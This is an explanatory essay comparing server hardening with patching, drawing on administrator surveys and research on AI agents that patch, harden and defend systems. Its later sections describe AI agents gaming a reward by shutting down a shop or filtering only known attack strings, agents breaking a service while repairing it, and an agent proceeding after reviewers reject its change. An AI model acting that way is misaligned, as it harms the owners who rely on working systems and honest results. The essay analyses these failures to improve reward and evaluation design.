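His starting point has held up so far. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July the institute had counted four publicly released models that could finish the same simulation. The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished it in one of ten.

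But the institute measured how well models attack a network, while Breunig's conclusion is about a different task, searching code for unknown flaws. A program of fixed size contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching and fixing should eventually find fewer, especially if developers stop adding new ones. Searching software for flaws won't fix a badly arranged network, though, so attackers might keep succeeding against it for as long as it stays that way.

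Breunig also says that the price of security depends on the market value of an exploit, and hardening can lower that value. Suppose one flaw in the retailer's shop gives access to customer data that criminals could sell for $500,000. An attacker might then spend $100,000 looking for it. If hardening limits the shop program to $20,000 worth of data, the same search would lose money, so the retailer can deter the attacker without outspending them. This wouldn't deter a government that wants one particular customer's records.

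### Breaches that need no new flaw

These arguments all concern software flaws, but still only 31 per cent of breaches start with an exploited flaw. In the others, the intruder may use a stolen password or persuade an employee to let them in. Verizon found that attempts to deceive people by text message and phone call succeeded 40 per cent more often than email phishing. An attacker who can get in by telephoning the help desk doesn't need to pay for an AI model to search for flaws.

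Even when an attack does exploit a flaw, a known one is often enough. Organisations had left most of the flaws in CISA's catalogue at least partly unrepaired, so attackers could keep using old exploits. This supports faster patching of flaws already on a public list, which has little to do with AI-driven discovery of new ones.

Flaws also matter less than one might expect once an attacker is inside. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* highlights a finding that 83 per cent of incidents in which intruders gained higher privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. Patching would not have stopped that step, but stricter limits on administrator accounts might have, and the Center recommends its own Controls and Benchmarks for this purpose. Axios reports that in July Rich Baich, AT&T's security chief, and Hugh Thompson, who chairs the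 RSA Conference, similarly urged companies to concentrate on preventing attacks, with multi-factor authentication and better control of identities.

These figures cover breaches up to October 2025, and the share that began with an exploited flaw had already risen by half in a year. It will probably rise further as exploits become easier to develop. Companies also leave weak settings in place long after somebody points them out. Among the outside suppliers in Verizon's data, half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took nearly eight months or longer to correct, more than five times the median for a patch.

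## Why is hardening harder to learn than patching?

In Verizon's data, weak passwords and permissions were corrected slowly, which fits a common belief that hardening is harder to learn than patching. A beginner can often install a patch correctly by following the developer's instructions, but hardening a server requires deciding what it should not be able to do.

| | Patching one flaw | Hardening a system |
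|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove a known flaw | Make attacks fail or achieve less, whichever flaw they use |
| Feedback | The old exploit stops working | Usually nothing happens |
| Knowledge needed | Which machines run the software, and what the patch changes | What the system is for, what it connects to and how attackers work |
| Stopping point | Every affected machine has the patch | None, unless someone sets one |

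The table makes patching look easier than many administrators find it, and it leaves out the large part of hardening that consists of working through a list.

### One flaw and every attack

Suppose the retailer installs a corrected version of log4j on its shop server. A tester sends the shop the hostile text that worked the day before, and the server no longer contacts the tester's machine. This directly tests whether the update fixed that flaw. The claim that the server is secure is harder to test because it covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, since the next one could succeed.

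In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Anderson drew the same conclusion from the tiger teams' tests in 1972. Saghir uses it to compare attackers with defenders. An attacker can prove that a flaw exists with one working exploit, but no number of examples can prove to a defender that all the flaws are gone.

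Testing can give good statistical evidence about failures that occur at random. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all succeed, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one request in 1,000 fails. But attackers don't choose their requests at random. Random typing will almost never produce `x' OR 'a'='a`, so an online shop with an SQL injection flaw in every form could pass all 3,000 tests.

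Saghir's argument separates attack from defence more clearly than it separates patching from hardening. A team that patches every flaw it finds still can't tell whether all the flaws are gone, so that question applies to patching too. A single patch is easy to check because its goal is small. Even then, rerunning the exploit shows only that the old attack fails, and a slightly different one may still reach the same flaw. The first corrected version of log4j had this problem in some configurations, and its developers had to publish another within days.

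Saghir also goes too far in saying that "nobody can check" the defender's claim. People can check claims about every item on a finite list. An administrator can confirm that all fifty servers have the egress rule by looking at each one, and Gaynor's program checks every database call in the source code. The proof for seL4 even covers every possible input, though only for the properties in its specification. The claim that "every attack fails" is hard to check because nobody can list all the attacks.

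A learner therefore does better with claims about the system than with claims about attackers. For example, a tester can check in a few minutes that the shop server can't open a connection to an unapproved address. Saghir makes a similar suggestion about bridges. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fail, but they can show that it withstands a particular load. In hardening, the difficult skill is choosing which claims to test.

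### Learning when nothing happens

If nobody breaks into the shop in the year after the retailer restricts its outbound traffic, the restriction may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried. Even someone who reasons perfectly would therefore have only weak evidence that the restriction works.

Suppose that a server like this one has a 10 per cent chance of a break-in each year. Its administrator thinks it equally likely that some new restrictions halve the risk or that they do nothing. The chance of a quiet year is 95 per cent if the restrictions work and 90 per cent if they don't, so after one quiet year the administrator's confidence in them should be:

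```
0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4 per cent
```

It started at 50 per cent. After ten quiet years it would have reached only about 63 per cent, and by then the retailer would probably have replaced the server.

Administrators get feedback much faster when a restriction is too tight than when it is too loose. If a new firewall rule blocks the payment company, orders stop and someone calls within the hour. An administrator who learns only from experience hears about most of the rules that are too strict and hardly any that are too loose, and so will tend to loosen rules.

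Staging an attack is one way to get better feedback, but it is limited by what the attacker knows, as Saghir points out in discussing AI systems that practise against each other. A trainee who practises against a colleague likewise learns to stop only the attacks that colleague knows. Logs can also help. Mozilla's staff found failed attempts to get past the frozen prototypes in theirs, but few hardening measures leave such a clear record of an attack they stopped.

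### What administrators say about their mistakes

Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, asked people who run computer systems about errors that had left those systems open to attack. They interviewed six operators recruited through a German network operators' chat channel and used the answers to write a questionnaire. Their analysis covers 221 current and former operators who completed it in the summer of 2017.

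Of these operators, 170 (77 per cent) said they had misconfigured a system in a way that affected security, and 68 (31 per cent) said at least one such error had led to a security incident. When asked about twelve specific kinds of error, 196 admitted to at least one, and the average operator had made more than four. Most of the operators had therefore made such errors without knowing of any incident that resulted.

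People do learn once they notice a mistake. In the survey, 82 per cent agreed that discovering a misconfiguration had made them more cautious. But the interviewees said they had discovered misconfigurations through an incident, an audit or luck. One operator came across exposed files while searching a shared folder for something else.

Dietrich and colleagues also asked operators what had caused the misconfigurations they had come across. Of the operators, 79 per cent had seen misconfigurations caused by lack of knowledge, 77 per cent by one person having sole responsibility for a system, and 76 per cent by lack of experience. A network engineer at a large healthcare provider said that soon after leaving school he had misconfigured a firewall and exposed countless internal hospital systems. He had received very little training, and his manager expected staff to work things out for themselves.

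The interviews suggest why such learning often stops too early. A former database administrator explained that someone setting up an unfamiliar system usually cares more about getting it to work than about finding the settings that make it secure. Once it works, they have no immediate reason to keep learning. Online tutorials can make this worse. To fix permissions errors, some recommend a command that gives every user full rights over every file in a folder. Another interviewee said that nobody with enough experience would do this, but beginners find the advice online and follow it.

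These results are weaker evidence of a difference between hardening and patching than they first appear. Missing or late updates were among the most common errors that operators admitted making, and Dietrich and colleagues open their paper with the breach at Equifax, where staff had failed to install a patch for months. The survey shows that running systems securely is hard to learn, but it does not measure the difficulty of hardening and patching separately. The operators were volunteers, 46 per cent of them worked in Germany, and the published figures on causes give the share who had ever seen each cause, not how often they saw it.

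Provos doubts that knowledge is the main obstacle. He writes that most of the security chiefs he has spoken to already understand the limits of chasing individual flaws, but lack money, support from other executives, and engineers who can build the alternative. In the survey, by contrast, only 31 per cent of operators had seen financial decisions cause a misconfiguration. Both accounts may be right, because a security chief decides whether to fund a project such as egress control, while an operator has to write the firewall rules.

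A company can also make learning harder by punishing people who admit errors. In the survey, 77 per cent of operators agreed that blame-free reviews help uncover serious problems in company procedures. Only 26 of the 221 said their company budgets for mistakes.

### Knowing what the system is for

A security baseline supplies much of the knowledge that beginners lack, but it doesn't cover what their own server has to do. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary administrator, Alice, who wants to apply a CIS Benchmark with more than 500 rules to a server that runs essential business functions. An earlier study cited in the paper found that a computer running Windows 10 or Microsoft Office with its original settings satisfies about 17.7 per cent of the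 corresponding rules on average, so Alice starts with more than 410 rules that her server doesn't satisfy.

For each rule, she has to decide whether the threat it addresses matters on this server and whether applying it would break something. Stöckle and colleagues estimate that this takes more than six hours at one minute per decision, but two decisions for each of 410 rules would take nearly fourteen hours. A minute is also little time to find out whether an old payroll program depends on a particular network protocol.

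Few businesses will pay for this work on every server, so administrators usually apply only the rules they are sure about, or none. Stöckle and colleagues found that systems at two municipalities in southern Germany satisfied 12 and 35 per cent of the rules in their configuration guide. The first figure is lower than the average for untouched Windows machines, although that average may have been measured against a different guide. Both municipalities said they had many kinds of system, had to keep them available, and didn't want to risk breaking them.

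Their fear was reasonable, but it applied to only a few of the rules. When Stöckle and colleagues applied a CIS guide to a test system at Siemens, they had to leave out 9 of its 500 rules, and the other 491 caused no trouble. An administrator who knew which nine to omit could have applied the rest at once, but there are about five billion billion ways to choose nine rules from 500.

Alice can't find every problem by testing rules one at a time, because two rules can together cause a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose one rule lets the retailer's administrators log in to the shop server only from the office network. Administrators working at home can still reach the server by first connecting to the office through a remote-access service. If a second rule closes that service, nobody can repair the shop from home at night. Closing the service would have been harmless while the server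 accepted logins from anywhere.

### Finding the rule that breaks something

Stöckle and colleagues adapted a technique from software testing to find such rules. For a 507-rule CIS guide to Windows 10, they generated 305 selections of rules, arranged so that for any four rules, every combination of on and off appears at least once. A failure caused by four or fewer rules must then show up in the results.

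A script applies each selection of rules to a virtual Windows machine, tests whether the functions the owner needs still work, records the result and resets the machine. Another program sorts the results into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about which rules were on, and searches it for the smallest set of rules the administrator could leave out to keep those functions working.

They tried this on a short script that creates a user account with a password and then deletes it. The script worked on an ordinary machine but failed after they applied the whole guide. Testing all 305 selections of rules took 12 hours on two virtual machines. The script failed under 156 of them, about half, as one would expect if a single rule that was on in about half the selections was responsible. The program identified a rule requiring passwords of at least 14 characters. The script had been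 trying to set a six-character password, and it worked again once they left that rule out.

This result also shows a limit of the automatic method. Leaving out the password rule makes the script work again but permits short passwords elsewhere on the machine. If somebody can edit the script, giving it a longer password is the better repair. The method instead treats existing functions as fixed and removes the rules that break them. Stöckle and colleagues chose this approach because old programs are often difficult to change, which is a sensible reason for a payroll system from 2005 but not for a short script.

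In simulations with invented combinations of rules that cause failures, the method found the right answer in 77 per cent of cases, and in almost all the cases the researchers considered realistic. Nobody knows how often real failures involve several rules, so their judgment of what is realistic rests on an analogy with ordinary software faults. Cost is less of a worry, since they estimate that thirty rented machines could finish the work in two hours for about $3. The greater difficulty is that the method needs an automatic test for every function the business relies on, and most organisations have no such tests for their older systems. A quarterly report without a test could still fail three months later.

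### Why a score doesn't settle the question

Without clear feedback from attacks, a learner might look for a number that measures progress. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed one. They consider three kinds of resource that an attacker can use: *methods*, the parts of a program that receive or send data; *channels*, such as network ports; and stored *data items*, such as files, that the system shares with outsiders. Each resource contributes to the attack surface according to this formula:

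```
contribution = damage potential / effort
```

The damage potential of a method depends on the privileges it runs with, that of a channel on its protocol, and that of a data item on its type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must obtain before using the resource. A system gets three separate scores, which are the total contributions of its methods, its channels and its data.

An invented example shows how this works for the shop server. Suppose the retailer moves the shop program from the root account to an ordinary account and restricts the remote-administration port to administrators:

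| Resource | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, open to everyone (method) | 10 / 1 = 10 | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| Reports page, for staff only (method) | 10 / 5 = 2 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| Web port, open to everyone (channel) | 4 / 1 = 4 | 4 / 1 = 4 |
| Remote-administration port (channel) | 4 / 1 = 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Folder for customers' uploads (data) | 2 / 1 = 2 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

The score for methods falls from 12 to 3.6 and the score for channels from 8 to 4.5, while the score for data stays at 2. The system is safer, because an intruder would have fewer privileges and one fewer easy way in. But the search page still uses the vulnerable log4j, and installing the corrected version wouldn't change any of the scores. Manadhata and colleagues state that the measurement doesn't reflect code quality, so a system can have a large attack surface but few vulnerabilities. Their measure estimates how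 easily an attacker could use whatever flaws exist and how much damage would follow, and they intend it for comparing similar systems.

The result also depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. If root privileges count as 5 instead of 10, the score for methods starts at 6, and the same change reduces it by 40 per cent instead of 70. The three scores don't always produce a ranking either, since one server may do better on methods and worse on channels. Manadhata and colleagues checked the steps of their method by surveying twenty expert administrators and analysing two years of Microsoft security bulletins. That supports their choice of factors but doesn't show that servers with lower scores suffer fewer break-ins.

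Someone judged by the score could also improve it without doing much for security. If the shop had ten staff-only pages at 0.6 each, removing them would lower the score for methods by 6, twice what the search page contributes, but strangers could still attack the search page as easily as before.

A score against a baseline has a similar weakness. The simplest score is the share of rules that a machine satisfies, with every rule counting equally. A server that satisfies 499 of 500 rules scores 99.8 per cent, even if the rule it fails is the one that requires a password for the root account.

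Other weaknesses don't appear in the baseline. Dietrich and colleagues recount that in early 2015 more than 40,000 installations of MongoDB, a database program, were open to the internet without any login, and one of them contained millions of Mexican voters' records. An administrator could have applied an entire operating-system baseline to such a machine, opened the database's port because an application needed it, and still left the records open to anyone who connected. Compliance shows that somebody applied the listed settings, but whether those settings close the easiest way in depends on what else is on the machine.

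### Patching takes judgment too

Patching looks simple partly because people comparing it with hardening usually assume that the patch works. In *Keepers of the Machines*, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17. Of the 98 who answered a question about faulty updates, 96 had encountered them: 54 infrequently, 36 every few rounds of updates, and 6 in most rounds.

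Most administrators therefore test updates first. In the survey, 83 of the 102 described doing so. The most common method, used by 43, was to update a few machines, wait for complaints, then update the next group. Thirty had machines set aside for tests. Only 14 described good experiences with testing, and 12 said that finding a reliable way to test was the hardest part of updating. Administrators who test in stages may also leave the most important servers until last, sometimes for weeks or months, although those are often the ones strangers can reach.

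Fear of breaking a working system hinders both patching and hardening. One interviewee had stopped updating production machines because the updates caused more problems than skipping them did. The German municipalities had held back from hardening for much the same reason.

More recent work suggests that good testing is less common than official advice assumes. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of 220 administrators. Dedicated test environments were not widespread, and many people tried patches on a couple of machines instead. When deciding which patches to install first, 68 per cent never or only sometimes formally assessed the risks.

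The same paper cites a 2007 survey in which 50 administrators reported that 8.6 per cent of patches failed on average. At that rate, someone who installs twenty patches a month should expect one or two to fail. The nine rules that caused trouble at Siemens were 1.8 per cent of the guide. These figures can't establish which task is riskier, because one comes from administrators' estimates and the other from a single test system. But they don't suggest that a typical hardening rule is more likely to break something than a typical patch.

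A baseline seems more dangerous because people think of applying it all at once. If nine of its 500 rules are troublesome, applying them all together is certain to cause a failure. If Alice instead applied ten randomly chosen rules at a time, and each troublesome rule acted alone, about five batches in six would cause no trouble. When a batch did fail, she would have only ten rules to examine. Failures caused by several rules in combination would take longer to trace. Administrators already apply patches gradually in this way, so experience with one task helps with the other.

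Patching also requires a decision about timing. *Not as easy as just update* describes a 2002 model in which the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release, because by then other people had found the early errors in it. Now that an attacker can sometimes write an exploit within nine hours, waiting ten days would be reckless for a critical flaw in an internet-facing server. For a minor flaw in a machine that controls a production line, the old advice may still be reasonable.

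Administrators can learn more from strangers about patching than about hardening. Thousands of organisations install the same update in the same week, and the first to have trouble can warn the rest. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches that had no known problems at release. Administrators then reported faults in online communities, and Microsoft issued several further fixes and changed its official guidance. Other users of the same hardening baseline can warn the retailer about common problems, but nobody outside the company knows that its quarterly report depends on an unusual network port.

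### What can be taught by rule

Applying the settings in a baseline now takes little human effort. *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (2022) describes software that reads the text of published Windows guides and changes a machine's settings to match. It could extract and implement 83 per cent of the rules without manual effort and 96 per cent with very little. In a test on 12 guides with 2,014 rules, it implemented at least 97 per cent correctly.

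A trainee can learn the routine parts of hardening from written instructions: applying the rules in small batches, running the tests after each batch, recording every exception, and comparing the machine with the list of rules again the following night. Checking a restriction such as egress control can be just as mechanical.

Working out what a system needs is only partly routine. Provos's rollout of egress control begins with a traffic survey, which can miss rare connections and include ones left over from a supplier the company stopped using years ago. Someone who knows the business therefore has to decide which connections the server should make.

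Judgment matters most when a rule and a useful function conflict. Suppose an old payroll program works only with an insecure protocol that the baseline forbids. The company could replace the program, allow the protocol everywhere, or allow it on one machine and cut that machine off from the rest of the network. The right choice depends on facts that no baseline contains: whether the supplier still exists, how many people need the program, and what an intruder could do with the payroll records.

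Hardening also requires someone to decide when to stop. A patch is finished once every affected machine has it, but a server can always be restricted further, and no test can show that it is restricted enough. ASD's maturity levels set a stopping point by giving organisations a defined list to complete for a chosen level of attacker. Organisations must still choose the level by judging who might attack and how much the owner could bear to lose.

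People learn this kind of judgment mostly from others who already have it. Dietrich and colleagues recommend that a second person review sensitive changes, especially those made by junior operators, and that companies avoid making one person solely responsible for a system. A beginner could then apply the baseline and propose exceptions, and a colleague who remembers why the payroll server needs its own network could check the exceptions before they take effect.

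## How well can AI systems be taught to harden other systems?

Unlike a junior administrator, who can ask a colleague why the payroll server needs its own network, an AI model in training usually gets only a score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to do more of whatever earned high rewards.

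A model trained by reinforcement learning learns to do what the reward measures, which may differ from what its designers wanted. The designers need a verifier, an automatic test that checks whether an attempt succeeded, and verifiers are easier to build for patching than for hardening.

### Rewards for patching and for hardening

Suppose a certain input crashes the retailer's order form. A patching reward can give the model one point if that input no longer causes a crash and the program still passes its tests, and zero otherwise. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch as correct under the same two conditions. The tests keep the model from earning the point by deleting the order form. A slightly different input may still reach the flaw, but the designer at least knows which flaw and which program the reward covers.

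A hardening reward should also count attacks that nobody has tried and functions that nobody has tested, but the designer can only sample both. Saghir describes a similar difficulty in monitoring. If a model examines an alert and reports no intrusion, whoever assigns the reward can't yet tell whether the model is right or has missed an intruder. They may find out only months later, when stolen data goes on sale.

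### Full marks for closing the shop

A designer might record ten attacks on the retailer's shop server and give an AI agent one point for each attack that fails. If the agent can run any command on the server, it can score ten out of ten by stopping the shop program, because nobody can attack a program that isn't running. It loses no points for preventing customers from buying anything.

The designer then adds a usability test. A script opens the shop, places an order and pays for it, and if any of this fails, the reward is zero. The agent now has at least two better options. It can filter out requests that contain the exact text of the ten attacks, or it can restrict the server's outbound connections. To see which protects the shop better, the designer also runs ten new attacks that the agent hasn't seen. With invented figures, the results might be:

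| What the agent does | Recorded attacks stopped | Order test | Reward | New attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the shop program | 10 | Fails | 0 | 10 |
| Filters out the exact text of the ten attacks | 10 | Passes | 10 | 1 |
| Restricts outbound connections | 7 | Passes | 7 | 7 |

The usability test rules out closing the shop, but the text filter now earns the highest reward, even though it is almost useless against new attacks. Scoring the agent on new attacks would correct the ranking, though the score would still cover only attacks the designer thought of. The usability test also checks only orders, so an agent that blocks refunds, or a connection that the quarterly report needs, still gets its full reward.

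In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a group of cooperating agents repair flaws in a small web application. In up to 60 per cent of cases, the attack failed but the application no longer worked properly, which can happen when, for example, a critical file is deleted. The researchers had not trained these agents with a reward, so agents can break a service even without being rewarded for it.

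### Simple and detailed rewards

Designers often try to prevent such results by adding a penalty to the reward for each thing they don't want. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether this works in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They used reinforcement learning to train defenders in two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE, in which an attacker spreads from machine to machine. The defender can look for compromised machines, restore them to a clean state or place decoys. The standard rewards in these simulators deduct points for compromised machines and for some actions, such as restoring a machine.

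Bates and colleagues, who work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, compared the standard rewards with simpler ones. They trained 25 defenders for each arrangement and tested each over 1,000 simulated attacks. They also changed how the simulators measure success. Normally a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same turn doesn't count as compromised, but here it did. The table gives the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better:

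| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each turn with no compromised machine | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| The same, minus a point for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Minus a point for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Standard detailed penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Minus a point for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst outcome was the loss of every machine; in MiniCAGE, it was disruption of the main operational server. Penalising only that outcome worked badly because the penalty became rare as the defender improved, leaving it little to learn from.

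The Yawning Titan results strongly favour a simple reward for keeping the network clean, and its advantage generally grew with network size, which ranged from 2 to 50 machines. The MiniCAGE results, 1.29 and 1.41, are much closer, and their confidence intervals overlap. In the worst 5 per cent of MiniCAGE tests, the simple reward did worse, averaging 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02 for the standard reward.

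Defenders trained with the simple reward also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per simulated attack, compared with 0.03 for those trained with the standard reward. Bates and colleagues still consider the simple-reward defenders better aligned with the owner's goals, because they mostly confined the attacker to staff computers, which have the fewest privileges. A factory owner might disagree if the operational server controls production. Whoever chooses the reward has to decide which losses matter, since more training can't resolve that question.

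The defenders' performance also depended on the attacker's timing. In Yawning Titan, defenders trained with the best reward allowed an average of 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first in each turn, but 4.50 when the order of moves varied. Real attackers don't take turns, and they change their methods, whereas the simulated ones followed fixed strategies.

The defender could not switch the network off in either simulator, and neither simulator measured whether staff could do their work. This made the simple reward safer than it would be elsewhere. On a real network, an agent could earn a point every turn by disconnecting everything. The experiment is also more informative about rewards than about hardening, because the defender mostly cleaned up machines after the attacker had taken them over.

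### How well AI systems patch

Most other experiments don't train a model. Researchers give an existing language model some tools, let it attempt a change, and include the result in the instructions for its next attempt. The model itself stays the same, so whatever it learns lasts only for that session. A verifier is still essential for determining which attempts to keep.

Automated patching has a longer history than automated hardening, partly because of contests run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2013 to 2016, automatic systems used rigid, hand-built methods to find and patch flaws in compiled programs. In its later AI Cyber Challenge, systems used large language models to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in the source code of real open-source projects. According to Xu and colleagues, the finalists in August 2025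 together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and correctly patched 43, though no single system necessarily did this well.

Xu and colleagues ran their own experiment on 19 flaws from the contest in six Java projects, including log4j. They built three kinds of patching system: one that always followed the same steps, one with a single agent that chose its own steps, and one with several specialised agents. They compared these with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent. Claude Code repaired 16 flaws, and the best specialised system, a group of agents using GPT-5, repaired 13. Claude Code also used considerably more tokens.

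These are good results, but the systems had a lot of help. For each flaw, they received an input that triggered it, a set of tests, and the code change that had introduced it. A developer fixing a bug from 1998 may not know which change introduced it. Any patch also counts as a success if it stops the supplied crash and passes the supplied tests. Cloudflare has seen patches that fixed a flaw but quietly broke something else, so a successful patch might still break functions the tests miss.

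CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, patches individual flaws and also rewrites code to remove vulnerability classes. Google DeepMind's main example of such rewriting is libwebp, a widely used image library with a buffer overflow that attackers exploited in 2023. CodeMender annotated parts of the library with the size of each buffer, and the compiler uses these annotations to insert checks much like those in hardened libc++.

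Automated checks can verify this kind of hardening unusually well. The compiler can reject code that uses a buffer without a known size, and ordinary tests can show whether images still open. Gaynor's rule for database queries would also suit an AI agent, because a simple program can confirm that every query follows it. The compiler and this program both check every place in the code where the mistake could occur, so nobody has to guess which attacks to try. CodeMender's reliability at such work is harder to judge because the system is proprietary, as Xu and colleagues point out, and the published examples are successes that Google DeepMind chose to describe.

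Researchers have built many more agents for attacking systems than for repairing them. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They list 25 papers whose agents use penetration-testing tools, which imitate attackers, and six with an agent whose role is to write patches. Their list of agent roles has no separate entry for hardening. They group program repair, patch writing, code hardening and enforcing security rules into one area, "repair and hardening", so the size of that area wouldn't show how much of the research concerns hardening alone.

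### Applying a published baseline

Software can already check most of the settings in a security baseline, so an AI agent can use those checks to verify its work. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could bring Linux machines into line with one such baseline, a DISA STIG. The system, also called SHIELDS, starts with OpenSCAP, a free scanner that lists the rules a machine doesn't satisfy. One agent decides which of these findings are safe to work on. A fixed filter excludes rules about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could stop the machine from starting.

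A second agent proposes a fix for each remaining finding, and two more agents review it. The second agent then runs the commands, and OpenSCAP rechecks only that rule. If the rule still fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

Hamara and colleagues ran SHIELDS with six models on three virtual machines. The best result came from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which fixed 110 of the 150 findings (73 per cent) on the machine with the most findings. Larger models weren't always better. Trinity Large, with about 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), fixed only 37 of the 150, while a 21-billion-parameter model fixed 89. Hamara and colleagues suspect that skill in using tools to inspect the machine mattered more than size. The results are encouraging for organisations that can't send details of their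 systems to an outside AI company, since they could run one of the smaller models themselves.

The 73 per cent result depends heavily on the machine tested. On the machine with the fewest findings, no model fixed more than 4 of the 11 (36 per cent). Hamara and colleagues think that all three machines shared some difficult findings and that the longer lists added mechanical ones, such as wrong file permissions. An organisation that has already fixed the easy findings should therefore expect a result closer to 36 per cent.

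The totals are also unclear. The paper describes the largest machine as having about 250 initial findings, but the results include only 150, and Hamara and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the other 100 were findings that SHIELDS didn't attempt, it fixed 44 per cent of the total.

A more serious gap is that the SHIELDS experiment didn't test existing repair scripts on the same machines. OpenSCAP can generate such scripts for many rules. The earlier software for applying Windows guides dealt with a different operating system and different rules, but its success shows that older automation can do well on this kind of work. SHIELDS might be most useful for the findings that scripts can't fix, but the results don't show how many of those it fixed.

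In this experiment, a change succeeds if OpenSCAP accepts the setting. One of the reviewing agents checks that the machine is still reachable and that critical services such as remote login still run. But the reviewers don't yet consider what software the machine is meant to run, so a change that disabled an old payroll program would count as a success.

The review is also weaker than Hamara and colleagues suggest. They say both reviewers must approve a change before it is made, but their published instructions tell the repairing agent to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections. That may be tolerable on a virtual machine that researchers can reset, but it would be reckless on a company's only payroll server.

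### Stopping a known attack

After a scan confirms that a setting is in place, replaying an attack shows whether it makes a difference. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a record of an attack and asked them to change a network so that the same attack would not get as far. They built three office networks of different sizes, with Linux computers attached, in an emulator that runs the manufacturers' real firewall, switch and router software on virtual devices.

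An attack program called Caldera carried out four scripted attacks: stealing files, encrypting them for ransom, smuggling data out through DNS lookups, and moving from one machine to another. Each began with the attacker already inside. One agent suggested a change, another turned it into commands, and a third criticised the commands. The second agent revised them until the third approved or the revisions reached a fixed limit. Caldera then repeated the attack. A change counted as successful if a smaller share of the attack's steps worked and the compromised computer could still contact one local machine and fetch one page from the internet.

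The agents all used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 583 attempts. A single agent doing all three jobs with the same model and tools succeeded in 10.7 per cent of 600. The divided system still reached 38.6 per cent when it couldn't revise its commands, so most of the improvement came from dividing the jobs. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that several agents didn't consistently beat one at patching.

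Frydman and colleagues also kept the successful changes in place and added new ones. The share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points and then stopped falling after roughly four changes. Success also varied greatly with the kind of change, as the main categories show:

| Kind of change | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accounts from running certain programs | 39 | 82.1% |
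| Tightening permissions and logins on a computer | 341 | 63.3% |
| Firewall rules on the computer itself | 20 | 25.0% |
| Dividing the network | 19 | 15.8% |
| Filtering traffic at a network device | 139 | 5.8% |

The success rates at the top of the table overstate how well the agents hardened the systems. Many of the changes removed permission to run a program that Caldera's script used, such as the download tool `curl`. A human attacker could switch to another tool, which Caldera couldn't do. Some hardening attempts failed because the script used an equivalent program that the agents had left alone. Blocking `curl` might also break the company's nightly backup, which neither connection test would detect. A change could even count as successful if it disrupted one minor step but the attacker still got the files.

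The failures at the bottom have more than one cause. Frydman and colleagues found that the agents often wrote a correct filtering rule but put it in the wrong place. Some rules were on devices that the attacker's traffic didn't pass through. Others came after a rule that allowed the connection they were meant to block. Both mistakes are familiar to human network engineers, and the agents that reviewed the text of a rule couldn't detect them.

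The test was also unfavourable to egress control. The compromised computer had to be able to fetch a page from the internet, so a firewall that refused all unapproved connections would fail unless someone had approved that page. The agents got no credit for cutting off the attacker's commands, which travelled outside the emulated network. Frydman and colleagues also told the agents not to propose allowlists that permitted the protocol the attacker used to send out data. If the attacker used HTTPS, for example, an agent couldn't propose letting the retailer's server contact only its payment company over HTTPS. The 5.8 per cent therefore shows that these agents were poor at placing filters, but it doesn't measure how much a well-placed filter would help.

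### Training against an attacker

A scripted attack is easy to defend against once the defender has seen it. Instead, an attacking agent and a defending agent can improve together. Saghir explains the appeal by comparing this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Nobody could tell AlphaZero whether a given move was the best, but the end of each game showed who had won. In security, the attacking agent's actions are known, so the designer can score the defender on whether it detected or stopped the attack.

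Huang and colleagues tried a version of this in two settings, with the agents taking turns. They didn't train either agent, and both started afresh each round. Only the system they worked on kept its changes, so any improvement was in that system, and the defending agent would be no better at defending a new one.

In the first setting, one agent attacked a pharmacy management program with ten known flaws and another repaired it. Both used Gemini 3.0 Flash. The attacker had up to 30 steps to find a way in and then wrote a report, which the defender used to correct the program's code. By the fifth round, the program withstood attack and still worked in 90 per cent of cases. It had already overtaken the cooperating agents' result in round three, at 80 per cent. None of the repairs broke the service. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's reports, which showed exactly where the problem was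 and so gave the defender less reason to make sweeping changes.

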